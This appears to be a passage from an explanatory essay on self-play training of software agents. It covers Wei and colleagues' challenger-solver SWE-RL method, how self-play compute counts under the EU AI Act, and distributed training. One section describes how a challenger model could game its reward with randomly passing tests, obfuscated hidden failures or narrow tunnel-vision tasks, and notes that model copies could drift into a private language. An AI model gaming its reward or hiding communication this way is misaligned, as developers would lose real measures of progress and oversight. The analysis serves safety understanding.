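### When the program sets its own tasks

If a fixed set of problems limits learning, the model can write new ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one language model in two roles. The challenger inserts a bug into a real software project and supplies tests that expose it. The solver then tries to repair the code.

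The solver gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The challenger's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed. It is 1 − 1.8*s* if some attempts succeed and others fail, −0.8 if all or none succeed, and −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks. The challenger therefore gets the highest reward for a bug that is difficult but solvable.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the challenger's expected reward for a valid bug is

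1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)^8.

This is highest when *p* is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best value at around 0.2.

But a clever challenger can reach this success rate without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, it could make the result depend on an arbitrary calculation from the solver's code. If it can't change the tests at all, it could hide a random failure in the program and make the code too confusing for anyone to find it. The challenger then gets its maximum reward however capable the solver becomes, and learning stops.

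A challenger can also stall learning when it has no control over the tests. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for example, the challenger can keep lengthening the numbers to hold the success rate at its target level, and never set any other kind of problem. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision challenger. It could arise in any system that chooses its own tasks.

Go players don't have this option, because the rules determine who wins and neither player can change them. An opponent can create difficult positions only by playing well enough to reach them. Even so, KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones shows that two-player self-play can also neglect part of a game.

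Wei and colleagues propose limiting the self-play. The challenger should base its tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents. It should also stay close to its original instructions, so that it learns to produce valid tasks of reasonable difficulty without learning the strategy that maximises its reward. Developers shouldn't expect self-play to improve how a model communicates with people unless the model keeps training on human language, since two copies of a model could drift into a private language.

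The experiments didn't run long enough to test the warning. Over 150 updates, the model's share of problems solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on tasks people had written or selected. Training only on bugs from earlier self-play worked less well, so a changing supply of tasks helped.

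There were milder signs of the problem, though. When told only to introduce a bug, the challenger mostly made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less. Telling the challenger to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Rewarding it for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it only for valid bugs. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from. For now, that noise may also keep the challenger from learning to exploit its reward.

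### What counts as training compute

All these systems use much of their computation to generate data, so the reported training compute depends on whether the total includes data generation. Counting only the learner's updates would leave out more than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's computation.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra legal obligations, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 of the Act counts synthetic data generation toward that total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, when the purpose is to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count it.

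A Go program isn't a general-purpose model, but a language model trained on the results of extensive search could have a similar ratio of generation to learning. If its updates took 10^23 operations, it would be a hundred times below the threshold counting only those. Including generation at AlphaGo Zero's ratio of 365 to 1, the total would be 3.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

Without search, the correction is much smaller. A common estimate is 6 operations per weight for each token a model learns from, and 2 for each token it generates. Wei and colleagues' model has 32 billion weights and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, so the updates took roughly 4.8 × 10^20 operations. Generating those tokens added 1.6 × 10^20, a third as many. Discarded attempts would add more.

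Wei and colleagues used 448 GPUs to generate attempts and 64 to train, so generation took seven-eighths of the GPU time but, by the estimate above, only a quarter of the operations. A language model writes one token at a time, which often leaves a GPU's arithmetic units idle, and the attempts also have to wait while programs and tests run. Estimating operations from GPU-hours therefore requires knowing how busy the GPUs were in each role.

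AlphaProof's training on variants is harder to classify. It updates the network's weights, as training does, but happens after someone gives the finished system a problem. A compute total that stops at deployment would omit it, even when it takes 500 TPU-days per problem.

### Sharing the work between distant machines

Because attempts are independent, the machines that generate them can be far apart. Finished attempts take up little space. With 8 bytes for each token and its probability, a batch of 16 million tokens from Wei and colleagues would take about 130 megabytes. A copy of the model's weights, at two bytes per weight, takes about 64 gigabytes, or 500 times as much.

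The weights are therefore the main burden, as they were for AlphaGo Zero, but language models have less room for delay. Wei and colleagues discarded attempts more than eight updates old, so each generator needed new weights at least every eight updates. This is manageable because the updates are few and large. Their run made only 150, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 700,000.

Even so, home computers are much less suitable here than they were for volunteer Go projects. Downloading 64 gigabytes over a 50-megabit connection takes almost three hours, and few home GPUs have enough memory to hold the model. Data centres with fast connections are a more realistic option.

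Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world used their computers to generate attempts, while separate machines trained the model and sent out new versions. For a later model, INTELLECT-3, the company used 512 GPUs in a single cluster. Low bandwidth requirements make distant hardware usable, but a developer who can get enough GPUs in one place avoids the delays and extra engineering.

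Distant contributors also have to be honest. The learner can confirm a result with little computation by rerunning a proof check or a set of tests. Confirming that an attempt came from the current model is harder, and it matters because the training method relies on the model's probabilities. INTELLECT-2 therefore included a way to verify the contributors' computations. Even when everyone is honest, differences between types of GPU could harm training, since small numerical mismatches within one system lowered the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.
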